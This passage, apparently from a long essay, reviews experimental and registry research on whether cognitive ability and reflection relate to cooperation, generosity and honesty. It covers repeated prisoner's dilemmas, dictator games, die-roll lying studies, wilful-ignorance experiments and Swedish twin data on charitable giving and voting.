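Low scorers also chose worse strategies. Proto's team estimates that by the last five games, 87% of the high scorers followed strategies that cooperate but punish defection, and only 4% always defected, compared with 44% of the low scorers. Given how the rest of their group played, always defecting earned these low scorers about 29 points a round, while a punishing strategy would have earned them about 36.

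When the chance of another round was only 0.5, cooperation was low in most groups of both kinds. The exception was one high-scoring session, where cooperation kept rising. Proto and colleagues exclude this session when they describe the groups as similar. It was one of only four high-scoring sessions, so the evidence that ability makes no difference in short games is weak. By the end of the short games, an estimated 40% of high scorers followed punishing strategies, compared with 23% of low scorers.

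These proportions fit the calculation of how much confidence a selfish player needs to cooperate. The high-scoring groups were close to the 38% threshold, and cooperating and defecting earned almost the same amount. The low-scoring groups had too few cooperators to make cooperation worthwhile, and 77% of their players always defected. About 60% of the high scorers also always defected, so high scorers had no general commitment to cooperating.

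The students' answers about their motives also give no sign that high scorers cooperated more because they had stronger moral feelings. The researchers asked whether they had cooperated because "I feel that is the right thing to do" or because "It makes me feel nice". The high-scoring and low-scoring groups' answers did not differ significantly on either question (p = 0.74 and p = 0.24). However, people may not know why they cooperate, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that the groups felt the same.

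Agreeableness, which includes warmth and consideration, showed almost the opposite pattern. Among students sorted by agreeableness instead of ability, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the opening round. The difference shrank as the less agreeable groups learned that cooperation benefited them. Agreeable students were nicer to strangers they knew nothing about, but students with higher ability were better at building an arrangement that helped both sides.

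Lower-scoring students did better when they played with higher-scoring ones. Over the first dozen games, cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in the low-scoring sessions than in sessions not sorted by ability, which reduced each player's earnings by around 3.5 points a round. In the mixed sessions, cooperation rose among both groups and their earnings converged, so the higher scorers do not appear to have exploited the lower scorers. They may have taught them to cooperate, since high scorers punished defection at least as reliably as low scorers did, and players can learn the consequences of defecting more easily from a partner who always responds to it.

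### Evidence from other cooperation games

Comparisons between universities also link ability to cooperation in repeated games. Garett Jones (2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas that researchers had run at different American colleges. According to *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, students cooperated 5% to 8% more for every 100-point increase in their college's average score on the SAT, the main American university entrance test. Selective colleges differ from others in many ways, including how rich their students are, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment at a single university.

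Cooperation may depend more on the ability of the pair than on that of the individual. According to the review in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues had people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and found that a player's own ability did not predict how much that player cooperated, but the pair's average ability did predict how often the two cooperated with each other. This makes sense if able players differ mainly in how they respond to cooperation, since that matters only when their partner has cooperated.

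In games with no later rounds, the link between intelligence and cooperation tends to disappear or reverse. Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) found that more intelligent people were more likely to defect in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Nielsen and colleagues (2014) found that people who contribute nothing in a public goods game score higher on a test of careful thinking than people who contribute when others do. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* also reviews work by Yamagishi and colleagues, who found that people who make consistently self-interested choices tend to have higher IQs. But psychological assessments suggested that these people behave selfishly only when they expect no later consequences.

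The trust game combines both situations, because the player who sends money may get more back, while the player who returns it has nothing further to gain. *To Trust, or Not to Trust* (2015) reports two studies in which people who did better on a test of careful thinking sent more money but did not return significantly more. Returning money requires decency, whereas sending it can be a good bet that a stranger is decent, and able people seem readier to make that bet.

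Burks and colleagues (2009), as reported by Proto's team, found a more complicated pattern in the same kind of game. High scorers again sent more. When returning money, they gave back more than others did to a generous sender and less than others did to a stingy one. This benefits people who start generously but doesn't help those who can't afford to.

### When players know each other's scores

Players in these experiments did not know how intelligent their partners were, though in ordinary life people usually have some impression. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) tested whether this knowledge changes how people play. One hundred people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt took the Raven test and then played the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 0.75 chance of another round. In half of the design, the screen showed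 each player their own score and a narrow range containing their partner's. In the other half, it showed neither.

When the scores were visible, players were less likely to open with cooperation against someone less able than themselves. The odds fell by almost 80%, and the probability by about 12 percentage points. The drop was larger when the gap in scores was wider. Players facing someone more able also seemed to cooperate less, but the evidence was weaker (significant only at the 10% level).

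Lambrecht and colleagues conclude that the information changes the behaviour of the abler player more than that of the weaker one. Their figures for the opening round hardly support this, because the estimated drops in the odds are close (80% and 73%) and both are very imprecise. Their estimates of players' strategies support it somewhat better. In the first half of the session, the share who always cooperated fell from about 10% to 1% among players who knew they were the abler one, while the share who always defected fell from 25% to 17% among players who knew they were the weaker one. The weaker players appear to have become more trusting, while their partners trusted them less.

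When scores were visible, the weaker players earned 2.3 points less in the opening round, while the abler players' earnings did not change significantly. The abler players seem to have guessed that a less able partner would be less likely to understand the bargain and stick to it. The guess has some basis, since low scorers in Proto's experiment broke off mutual cooperation more often, but acting on it penalises people who would have kept the bargain.

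If able people cooperate because they expect a return, they have less reason to cooperate with anyone they consider incapable of giving one. Someone moved by concern for others would not need a return, and might make more allowance for a partner who is likely to make mistakes. The abler players did this in one respect. When they knew their partner was weaker, they more often retaliated only once for each defection, instead of for the rest of the game. Lambrecht and colleagues point out that this is also more profitable when a partner is likely to make mistakes.

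The same researchers had another 330 people play a different game, the battle of the sexes. The two players have to settle on one of two outcomes, each of which favours one player, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In a version where the favoured player got 48 points and the other got 25, more able players insisted on the better share more often when scores were visible, by about 6 percentage points. They did not get it more often. Pairs failed to agree more often, and less able players got their own preferred outcome less often.

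In a second version, the disadvantaged player got only 12 points. The result reversed, and weaker players obtained their preferred outcome about 5 percentage points more often when scores were visible. Although the study's summary describes this as abler players conceding, the change in abler players' choices was not statistically significant, and there are signs that weaker players became more insistent. With only 12 points on offer, weaker players had little to lose by holding out, and abler players may have expected them to do so. The payoffs explain the concession well enough without assuming that abler players were generous.

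### Giving with nothing to gain

Repeated games can't show whether intelligent people would be kind to someone who could never repay them. To test that, researchers have mostly used the dictator game, with conflicting results. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) lists several laboratory studies that found a negative link between intelligence and giving, several that found no link and several that found a positive one. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how much generosity cost the giver.

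Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015) varied this cost directly in *Social preferences and cognitive reflection*. They asked 98 students in Rome to make 24 decisions each about how to divide money with another student, and analysed the choices of 96. They measured ability with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the answer is five. The test measures both arithmetic and the habit of checking one's first thought, so it measures intelligence less directly than a Raven test does.

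Students who got at least two problems right were the "reflective" group, and those who gave at least two of the tempting wrong answers were the "impulsive" group. When giving cost the dictator money, reflective students gave 7.9% of the possible amount and impulsive students gave 11.5%. When the dictator's own payment was fixed, so that giving cost nothing, reflective students gave 74% and impulsive students gave 64%. When raising one player's payment also raised the other's, both groups chose about 95% of the maximum.

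The same pattern appears in research that was not designed to look for it. Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2012, *Too smart to be selfish?*) gave 186 economics students at Rutgers University-Camden a dictator game in which they could keep up to $10. For 90 of them, the recipient received three dollars for each dollar given. Students with higher SAT maths scores gave more, students with better college grades gave less, and SAT verbal scores made no difference.

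Chen and colleagues also asked the students to make nine choices involving much smaller sums. In each, they could divide the money fairly, take slightly more for themselves or leave the other person worse off. Over all nine, a student could gain at most about 12 cents by being selfish, and a generous student could send the other person up to 75 cents more than an ungenerous one. Students with higher maths scores, higher verbal scores or better grades tended to be more generous.

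Chen's team offer a different explanation for the conflicting results in the dictator game. College grades depend on self-discipline and motivation as well as ability, and so do scores on tests with no reward for doing well. Everyone who takes the SAT has a reason to do well, so motivation should affect SAT scores less. On this view, ability makes people more generous, and studies that found the opposite were partly measuring motivation. This could be right, but only 86 of the students had SAT scores, and it doesn't explain why verbal scores weren't linked to giving in the dictator game.

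The next table compares these results with those of other studies, several of which Chen and colleagues describe. Millet and Dewitte (2007) asked people to rank imaginary divisions of money. Those who did well on a Raven test were more likely to favour giving the other person more than themselves when this did not reduce their own share. Brandstätter and Güth (2002) concluded that ability was unrelated to bargaining behaviour, yet they reported a correlation of −0.29 between test scores and giving (p = 0.04), figures that together imply about 50 players. Ben-Ner, Kong and Putterman (2004) found a negative link that was clearer among women than men. *The cognitive basis of social behavior* (Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González, 2015) reports two studies in which reflective people were more willing to help others at little or no cost to themselves.

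| Study | Measure of ability | Giving that clearly costs the giver | Giving that costs little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Ner and colleagues | Wonderlic test | Less | – |
| Brandstätter and Güth | Cognitive tests | Less | – |
| Benjamin and colleagues (2013) | School test scores | Little or no link | – |
| Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara | Cognitive Reflection Test | Less | More |
| Chen and colleagues | Maths SAT | More | More |
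| | Verbal SAT | No link | More |
| | College grades | Less | More |
| Millet and Dewitte | Raven test | – | More (imaginary money) |
| Corgnet and colleagues | Cognitive Reflection Test | – | More |

Every result in the last column is positive, but in the column for costly giving only the maths SAT result is. *Cognitive (ir)reflection* (Cueva, Iturbe Ormaetxe and colleagues, 2016), the largest collection of data, combined eight projects with almost 1,200 participants and also found that impulsive people showed more concern for how others fared than reflective people did. Ponti was an author of this paper too, so it isn't a wholly independent check on his results with Rodriguez-Lara.

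One possible explanation is that able people care about others a little and dislike waste. They help when it costs them little or nothing, because refusing would destroy value, but they won't give up much of their own money. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara add that impulsive people seem to dislike inequality in either direction. They give when they have more than the recipient, but withhold a free gift if it would leave the recipient with more than they have.

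Another possible explanation is that people who score badly on tests also make more mistakes in the games. Most dictators give little when giving is costly and a lot when it is free. Careless choices will on average be closer to the middle, so careless players will look generous in the costly game and mean in the free one, even if they are as generous as everyone else. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that students with higher scores and grades answered the nine small choices more consistently. The Rome data are some evidence against this explanation, because careless players should also have missed the best choice more often when both players' interests coincided, but the groups did equally well there.

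The differences are small in either direction, and most of the samples are small too. In Rome, Cognitive Reflection Test scores had a correlation of −0.09 with costly giving and 0.14 with free giving. The large meta-analysis of these games by Thielmann and colleagues covered personality traits and doesn't give an equally precise figure for ability.

Surveys give a more favourable picture of able people. Falk and colleagues (2018) questioned about 80,000 people in 76 countries, and those who rated themselves better at maths also tended to report more altruism. Both measures are self-reports, so self-flattery could account for some of the link. Guo and colleagues (2019) also relied on participants' descriptions of their own behaviour, and found that more intelligent people reported more helpful behaviour in daily life. *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study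 finds* (Tyshko, 2020) reports that Guo and colleagues linked this to greater empathy and a stronger sense of being a moral person.

Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) uses tax records, which are harder to exaggerate than self-reports, and reports that Swedes who score one standard deviation higher on intelligence tests are 40% more likely to donate to charity. Unlike a player in a dictator game, a donor has to choose a cause and remember to give, and intelligence may help with those steps.

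### Ability and cheating

Much of the research on cognitive ability and cheating concerns schools and universities. Paulhus and Dubois (2015) pooled this research in a meta-analysis, *The link between cognitive ability and scholastic cheating*, and found that students with lower cognitive ability cheat more.

This need not mean that able students are more honest. A student who expects to fail an exam may gain far more by copying from a neighbour than one who expects 95%, and this difference in temptation could explain the whole link. Personality and attitudes also matter. *Personality, attitude, and demographic correlates of academic dishonesty* (2020) reports that impulsivity, morality and a tendency to excuse bad behaviour are the strongest predictors of cheating.

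Die-roll tasks remove the difference in temptation, because everyone gains the same from a given lie and lying takes no skill. In *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, Ruffle and Tobol (2017) had 427 Israeli soldiers roll a die in private and report the number. Each point reported let a soldier leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday afternoon, so reporting a six after rolling a one gained two and a half hours. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance assessment reported lower numbers on average, which means they lied less. Ruffle and Tobol found the same among 156 civilians who rolled for cash, using two separate measures of cognitive ability.

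This is better evidence of honesty than the school studies provide, but it doesn't establish the motive. An able soldier may lie less because he objects to lying, thinks a six will look suspicious, or cares less about the reward. These experiments compared people who already differed in ability, so upbringing could have influenced both their scores and their honesty.

Faking a personality test is a form of dishonesty that cognitive ability could make easier. A job applicant who wants to seem conscientious has to work out which answers the employer would like. More able applicants should be better at this, and so should get more flattering scores when a job depends on them. *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores in selection situations*, a meta-analysis by Schilling, Becker and colleagues, describes earlier results as inconclusive and suggests that laboratory and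 workplace studies may differ because each method has its own weaknesses. A flattering score also doesn't prove faking, since some applicants who claim to be conscientious really are. And even if more able people fake more successfully, they may be no more willing to fake than anyone else.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* found no consistent link across 48 samples between general mental ability and any of the dark triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). This result supports neither the "evil genius" hypothesis that more intelligent people are more exploitative, nor the opposite idea that less able people use manipulation to make up for their disadvantage.

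### Creativity and dishonesty

Creative thinking might also make cheating easier by helping people invent excuses for it, as Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely argued in *The Dark Side of Creativity* (2012). In their experiments, creative people cheated more, and creativity predicted cheating better than intelligence did.

There are serious reasons not to rely on this work. Harvard University investigated four other papers that Gino co-wrote, concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies falsifying data. Harvard's four did not include the 2012 paper on creativity, but one of them, now retracted, covered almost the same subject and claimed that behaving dishonestly makes people more creative.

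The pooled cheating studies by Heck and colleagues offer a partial test of whether creative people cheat more, because the HEXACO measure of openness includes questions about creativity. If creative people were much more inclined to cheat, people who scored high on openness should have claimed undeserved prizes more often. Across nearly 5,000 responses, they did so slightly less often, if anything. The test is only partial because openness also covers curiosity and a love of art, which could hide a small effect of creativity, and because describing oneself as creative is different from producing original ideas.

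## Experiments that change how much people think or know

Reflective students in Rome gave less than impulsive ones when giving cost them money, and Israeli soldiers with higher cognitive ability lied less about their die rolls, but a confounder such as upbringing could explain either result. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who must answer quickly and who must wait, or who learns how a choice will affect someone else.

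These experiments are limited because experimenters can't make people more intelligent. They have mostly changed how much thought people put into a single decision, which is a poor substitute. Ten more seconds won't help someone solve a puzzle that is too hard for them, and an able person may need less time than others. Intelligence also affects behaviour slowly, through what people learn and the habits they form. In the Warwick experiment on repeated games, the high-scoring groups took around 20 rounds to pull ahead. Thinking clearly over a lifetime might therefore change how people treat each other even if a few extra seconds of thought don't.

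### Hurried and unhurried cooperation

Experimenters use several methods to make people rely on their first reactions. Under time pressure, participants have to decide within ten seconds, while a comparison group has to wait at least that long. Under mental load, they decide while holding a seven-digit number in memory, and the comparison group holds a three-digit one. In a method psychologists call depletion, experimenters first tire people with a demanding task. Others instruct participants, for example, to recall a time when trusting their intuition worked out well, or to decide with the heart.

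David Rand, a behavioural scientist, expected these methods to make people more cooperative. In daily life we mostly deal with people we will meet again, so cooperating usually benefits us and becomes a habit. In a single game with a stranger it doesn't benefit us, and people who stop to think will notice this. If Rand is right, reflection makes people more selfish in the situations where cooperating is the best evidence of kindness.

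*Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Rand, covered 67 studies with 17,647 participants. It separated pure cooperation, where a player has nothing to gain by cooperating, from strategic cooperation, where cooperating can benefit the player through its later consequences. Pure cooperation was 17.3% higher in relative terms when experimenters promoted intuition over deliberation, an absolute difference of about 6 percentage points, as in a rise from 35% to 41%. Strategic cooperation did not differ significantly.

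Deliberation did not increase strategic cooperation, which is another sign that thinking more does not have the same effect as being slightly more intelligent. By the end of the Warwick sessions, high-scoring groups cooperated about twice as often as low-scoring ones in a game where cooperation paid.

Rand's main result has not held up well. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) analysed 82 experiments in which a total of 29,315 participants played a prisoner's dilemma or public goods game only once. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by 2.2 percentage points. This effect depended on six experiments in which researchers told people to rely on emotion over reason, which raised cooperation by about 15 points. Without those six, the effect was 1 point and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.076).

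Kvarven's team suspect that people in those six experiments understood what the researchers wanted. Someone told to use her heart may take it as a request to be nice, whereas a ten-second limit gives no hint of which choice the experimenter hopes to see. Alternatively, appeals to emotion may be the only method that makes people rely on intuition, but Rand's theory gave no reason to expect that.

The two analyses also differ in how they treat participants who disobey the timing instructions. Many people told to decide within ten seconds take longer. Rand's main analysis left them out, while Kvarven and colleagues kept them in. Leaving them out can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose half of all participants are decisive and contribute 8 coins, the other half are hesitant and contribute 4, and speed changes neither amount. The hurried group and the waiting group would then both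 average 6 coins. If the hesitant people in the hurried group miss the deadline and the researcher drops them, that group's average rises to 8 while the waiting group's stays at 6, and intuition appears to raise contributions by two coins.

Kvarven and colleagues reanalysed earlier data and found that people who met the time limits did differ from those who didn't. When they excluded participants who hadn't complied, as Rand had, the effect became significant again, even without the six emotion experiments. Rand replied in 2019 that many experiments find no effect because too few participants comply or understand the game. But studies with better compliance did not find clearly larger effects, and a large replication of his original time-pressure experiment found no effect among people who understood the game.

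An effect of 1 point could still be real, since the margin of error runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points. An effect that size would mean that hurrying 100 people made one more of them cooperate, and a single experiment would need around 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So a little reflection doesn't seem to make people much more selfish, as Rand expected it would, and it doesn't make them more cooperative either.

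### Giving and lying

The effect on giving is even closer to zero. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) pooled 60 experiments in which 12,574 people divided money with a stranger or donated to charity. Encouraging people to rely on intuition reduced giving by 0.015 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.04. If the standard deviation of the gifts were $2, people encouraged to rely on intuition would give 3 cents less. Time pressure, mental load, depletion and reminders of intuition each had an average effect close to zero.

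An average of zero could result from effects in opposite directions. Thirteen of the 60 experiments found a significant effect, when chance alone would produce about three. Promoting intuition made people less generous in eight of these and more generous in five. Either reflection makes some people more generous and others less, or some researchers tried several analyses and reported the ones that gave significant results. Fromell and colleagues looked for differences by sex, size of the stakes, who received the money and where the experiment took place, and found little. They found mixed evidence that the effect depended on whether the experimenter described the choice as giving or taking.

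Fromell's team also ran an experiment that could detect a conflict between intuition and reflection even if its direction varied from person to person. If intuition favours generosity in some people and selfishness in others, and reflection favours the opposite in each, both groups should feel conflicted when they divide money, and resolving that conflict should use up willpower. The team found no evidence that choosing between one's own interests and another person's depleted willpower.

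If making people more or less reflective does not affect what they give, longer thought at the moment of choosing probably doesn't explain why the reflective students in Rome gave less. They may already have had different priorities, or more practice in thinking about money. But Fromell and colleagues left out choices where giving costs nothing, which is where the reflective students had been more generous.

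Reflection may do more for honesty. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis and colleagues, 2019) pooled 73 experiments in which 12,711 people could lie for gain, such as by misreporting a die roll or exaggerating how many puzzles they had solved. In 57 of the experiments, the cost fell on something abstract, such as the research budget. In those, people had 46% higher odds of lying when experimenters had reduced their capacity to reflect. If 26% of people normally lie, as in Heck and colleagues' pooled die-roll studies, that would raise the proportion to about 34%.

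In the other 16 experiments, lying hurt a particular person, usually another participant, and reducing reflection made no detectable difference. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people are immediately tempted to lie but also immediately reluctant to hurt someone, and that these impulses cancel out. Rand was a member of this team, and the explanation relies partly on his theory that intuition favours cooperation. Kvarven's analysis has since weakened that theory. The difference between the two kinds of victim is also uncertain, because a direct test of it gave a p-value of 0.052 and 16 experiments are too few for a precise estimate.

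The finding about abstract victims fits the result for the Israeli soldiers, whose lies also didn't obviously harm any particular person. Still, it concerns honesty more than kindness. People who have time to think may remember that lying is wrong, or that they like to see themselves as honest, without caring about a research budget. The experiments also compared people who had less chance to reflect than usual with people in ordinary conditions. They suggest that tired or distracted people lie more, but they don't show whether reflecting more than usual makes people lie less.

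### Not wanting to know

Knowing how one's choice affects somebody else has a much larger influence than thinking for longer. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang devised the standard experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). One participant chooses between options A and B, and the choice determines what that participant and an anonymous partner earn. The payoffs have two equally likely versions.

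| | Interests conflict | Interests coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the partner | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the partner |
| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the partner | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the partner |

The chooser always earns an extra dollar from option A, but doesn't know whether A costs the partner $4 or gains the partner $4. The chooser can find out for free by clicking a button. A decent person should click, because the right choice depends on the answer, yet 44% of choosers in the original experiment didn't. In a commentary that shares the original paper's main title, *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the findings in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that people were only reacting to the experimenter.

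*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and her colleagues, pooled later research of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. It found that 40% of people avoided the free information. When the experimenter told everyone that their interests conflicted with their partner's, 55% gave up the extra dollar or its equivalent, according to the team's Scientific American article, *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. Only 39% did so when they could remain ignorant. Eight of the 22 articles were unpublished, according to the British Psychological Society's digest, so selective publication is less of a worry here than in many fields.

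Experimenters assigned people to the two conditions, so the drop of about 16 percentage points is an effect of information and not of the kind of person who has it. A survey comparing informed and uninformed people would give a very different answer. Participants who chose to look were 7 points more likely to make the generous choice than participants whom the experimenter had told. Both groups knew the same thing, so the people who looked must have been kinder on average already.

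An invented group of 100 people shows how much this can matter. Their interests conflict with their partners', though they don't know it:

- 39 want to be fair, so they click, see the conflict and choose B.
- 16 would choose B if someone told them the consequences, but they don't click, and choose A.
- 45 choose A whatever they know, and 21 of them click anyway.

The figures of 40 people avoiding the information and 39 choosing B roughly match the real ones. Telling everyone the consequences would lead 16 more people to choose B, raising the total from 39 to 55. But 65% of the 60 people who clicked chose B, compared with none of the 40 who didn't click. Comparing only those two groups would suggest that knowledge raises generosity by 65 percentage points, about four times the true effect.

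Researchers disagree about how much of the ignorance is wilful. Vu's team argue in Scientific American that some people avoid the information so that they can be selfish without feeling bad. They reason that if confusion, laziness or indifference were the only causes, people who chose to look would have been no more generous than people whom the experimenter told. This holds for confusion but not for indifference. People who don't care about the partner have no use for the information, so they will often not click even if they need no excuse, and the people who do click will therefore be kinder than average.

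Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran a more direct test. In their control condition, the money that would normally go to the chooser went to a third person instead. Choosers then had nothing to gain and needed no excuse for selfishness, but many still didn't click. Exley and Kessler used the difference between the conditions, across four studies with 4,626 participants, to estimate that at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance serves to protect people's self-image. The rest may come from inattention, confusion, laziness or a reluctance to weigh one person's interests against another's.

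Small changes to the procedure also have a large effect on how many people stay ignorant of the consequences of their choices. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. In one experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant when the computer revealed the payoffs by default. Time pressure makes people less likely to look at the payoffs. Reflection could therefore make people kinder by giving them a chance to find out whom they might be hurting, even though it has little effect on giving when they already know the consequences.

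Curiosity could help in a similar way. Someone who clicks out of curiosity will learn that taking $6 leaves her partner with $1, and may then find it hard to take the $6. As Hume would have expected, she must already feel uneasy about knowingly hurting people, though she needn't discover anything about right and wrong. The facts changed the behaviour of roughly one person in six, while 45% took the larger sum knowing what it would do to their partner. Even among those who had chosen to look, 36% took it.

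Grossman and Hua note that people often do seek information when it doesn't increase their moral obligations. The same person may therefore be curious in those cases but avoid information that could require her to give something up. A general questionnaire about how much people enjoy learning would not detect this difference.

### Words about science

Another group of experiments tested whether merely thinking about science makes people behave better. *Does “Science” Make You Moral?* (Ma-Kellams and Blascovich, 2013) argued that people associate science with fairness and progress that benefits everyone. In three experiments, participants unscrambled ten sentences. For some participants, half of the sentences contained the words "logical", "hypothesis", "laboratory", "scientists" or "theory". Psychologists call this technique priming.

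Participants who saw the science words condemned a date rape in a story more strongly, and said they were more likely to donate to charity, give blood or volunteer. In the last experiment, 43 students each divided $5 with an anonymous stranger. Those who had seen the science words kept $2.24 on average, and the others kept $3.04 (p = 0.046). Science students also condemned the rape more strongly than students of other subjects did, but they had chosen their subjects themselves.

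This is weak evidence. The three experiments had 33, 32 and 43 participants, and their p-values were 0.040, 0.024 and 0.046, none far below 0.05. The article originally gave the sums students kept as $2.71 and $2.84, a difference far too small to be significant in a group that size. Ma-Kellams and Blascovich (2013) corrected these figures in *Correction* and disclosed that the giving experiment had a third condition, which they dropped on a reviewer's advice. In the story experiment, two people in the comparison group rated the rape at only 10 and 40 on a 100-point scale of wrongness. These two answers account for more than half of the difference between the groups.

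*When Science Replaces Religion* (Yilmaz and Bahçekapili, 2015) tried to repeat the work with students in Istanbul. Among 83 students who read a similar date-rape story, the science words made no significant difference, but about two thirds of the students gave the maximum rating, which left little room for a difference. Among 58 students who read milder stories, those who had seen the science words were harsher on drivers who hit a cat and left it injured (87 against 72 out of 100), but not on a man who kept a friend's winning lottery ticket.

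A third experiment, with 177 students, tested which associations of science might be responsible. Words about authority, such as "court", "judge" and "police", made students harsher on the drivers. Words about analysis, such as "logical" and "rational", did not. If science words have any effect, it may come from reminding people of authority and its rules, which has little to do with understanding the world. Yilmaz and Bahçekapili also measured only what people condemned, not whether science words make anyone more generous. They acknowledge that the original findings may be spurious.

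Priming now has a poor reputation. In the most famous priming experiment, people who had unscrambled sentences containing words about old age walked away more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that large preregistered studies failed to reproduce the effect and that priming theorists have largely abandoned the field. Without a large replication of the giving experiment, there is little reason to believe that a few words about science make people more generous.

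### Making people curious

None of these experiments made anyone more curious, so they can't show whether becoming more curious makes people kinder. Kashdan's team, who linked curiosity to restraint under provocation, called for experiments that deliberately raise curiosity. Researchers could ask everyone the same intriguing quiz questions, make a randomly chosen half wait for the answers, and give everyone a chance to help a stranger while that half is still waiting.

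The kind of help would matter. The curious participants might help less if helping delayed the answers, because they were impatient, or more if it meant listening to the stranger's life story, because they wanted to hear it. Giving money to someone they would learn nothing about would be a better test of concern for the other person, provided that giving did not change when they got the answers.

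## Population records and schooling reforms

Population records can help show how able or well-schooled people treat others over the years, while experiments can show how ten more seconds of thought or one extra fact affects a single decision. Every resident of Sweden has a personal identity number, so researchers can link a test someone took at 18 to tax, voting, vehicle and court records from decades later. The people in these records weren't trying to impress a researcher, and the records cover thousands of times more people than most laboratory studies.

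However, intelligence and years of schooling are not randomly assigned. Researchers have dealt with this mainly by comparing brothers, who share much of their background, and by studying reforms that kept some pupils in school longer than others.

### Giving, voting and cars in Sweden

The economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson conducted the largest study of ability and helpful behaviour in daily life. In the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2025, they linked the test scores of 1.2 million Swedes to records of charitable giving, voting and car ownership. Nearly all were men born between 1951 and 1979, who had to take the armed forces' entrance tests at 18 or 19. The tests covered logical, verbal and spatial ability and technical understanding. High scorers got more attractive postings, so the men had a reason to try. This reduces the concern Chen and colleagues raised that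 test scores partly reflect motivation.

In their working paper, Elinder and Erixson counted a man as a donor if he gave at least 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. The charities reported these gifts to the tax agency themselves, so a donor didn't need to understand the tax rules to appear in the data. A man counted as a voter if he voted in the 2009 European Parliament election. The third measure was whether anyone in his household owned a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity between 2007 and 2015.

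Uppsala University gives the published results as relative increases for each extra standard deviation of ability, about 15 IQ points. These increases are easier to interpret alongside the share of men who did each thing, which can be calculated from the working paper. The last column gives each result as a correlation.

| Behaviour | Share of men | Relative increase | Increase in percentage points | Correlation with ability |
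|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 17% | 40% | 7 | 0.19 |
| Voted | 43% | 31% | 13 | 0.26 |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 12% | 14% | 1.7 | 0.05 |

The 40% increase means only that about 24 out of 100 men gave instead of 17. The correlation of 0.19 is about as strong as the one between honesty-humility and generosity in laboratory games. The correlation for cars is tiny, and it is distinguishable from zero only because the sample is enormous.

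Men with the highest of nine possible scores, an IQ above about 126, were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest, an IQ below about 76. Giving rose at every step in between. Scores on the logical and verbal tests predicted all three behaviours better than scores on the spatial and technical tests.

About 3,200 women had volunteered for the tests, and those who scored higher also gave and voted more. Their increase in giving, 6.8 percentage points, was almost the same as the men's, but the relative increase was only 22% because many more of these women than men gave overall. Test scores had no clear link with cars among women.

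### What twins can rule out

Intelligent men tend to have intelligent parents, who may have taught them to give and vote. Elinder and Erixson compared twin brothers to remove such influences. Twins usually have the same parents, home, neighbourhood and school, so none of these can explain why one gives and the other doesn't. The published analysis covers 5,786 pairs, according to Petrova (2026), *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*.

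In 100 pairs of twin brothers where one scored a standard deviation higher than the other, about five more of the higher scorers than of the lower scorers would have given to charity, by the working paper's estimates, and about five more would have voted. When Elinder and Erixson ignored which twins were brothers, the gaps among the same twins were about eight for giving and 13 for voting. Petrova reports that shared background explains about half of the original link overall, and that the difference in car ownership between brothers is not statistically significant in the published version.

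The comparison removes only part of the influence of genes. In the working paper, two men counted as twins if they had the same biological parents and were born in the same quarter of the same year. This includes both identical twins, who share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other brothers. Only pairs with different scores provide evidence about the effect of ability, and fraternal twins' scores differ more often, so fraternal pairs probably provide a disproportionate share of the evidence. Genes that affect both reasoning and generosity could therefore explain some of the remaining link, as could anything that happened to only one brother, such as a serious illness or an inspiring teacher.

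Personality could also differ between twins. At enlistment, psychologists had rated each man's emotional stability, sociability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Other researchers have found that this rating predicts earnings better than intelligence does. But when Elinder and Erixson compared twins with equal test scores, the rating predicted none of the three behaviours. They had no measure of empathy, the trait most relevant to Hume's view.

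Able men gave more often, but their higher incomes did not explain this. Education explained some of it. That may be because schools and universities make people more generous, or because people who stay in education would have given anyway. Schooling reforms can help to separate these possibilities.

### Kindness or the means of expressing it

Even if ability makes people donate and vote more, it may not make them care more, because these behaviours are easier for able people for reasons unrelated to concern for others.

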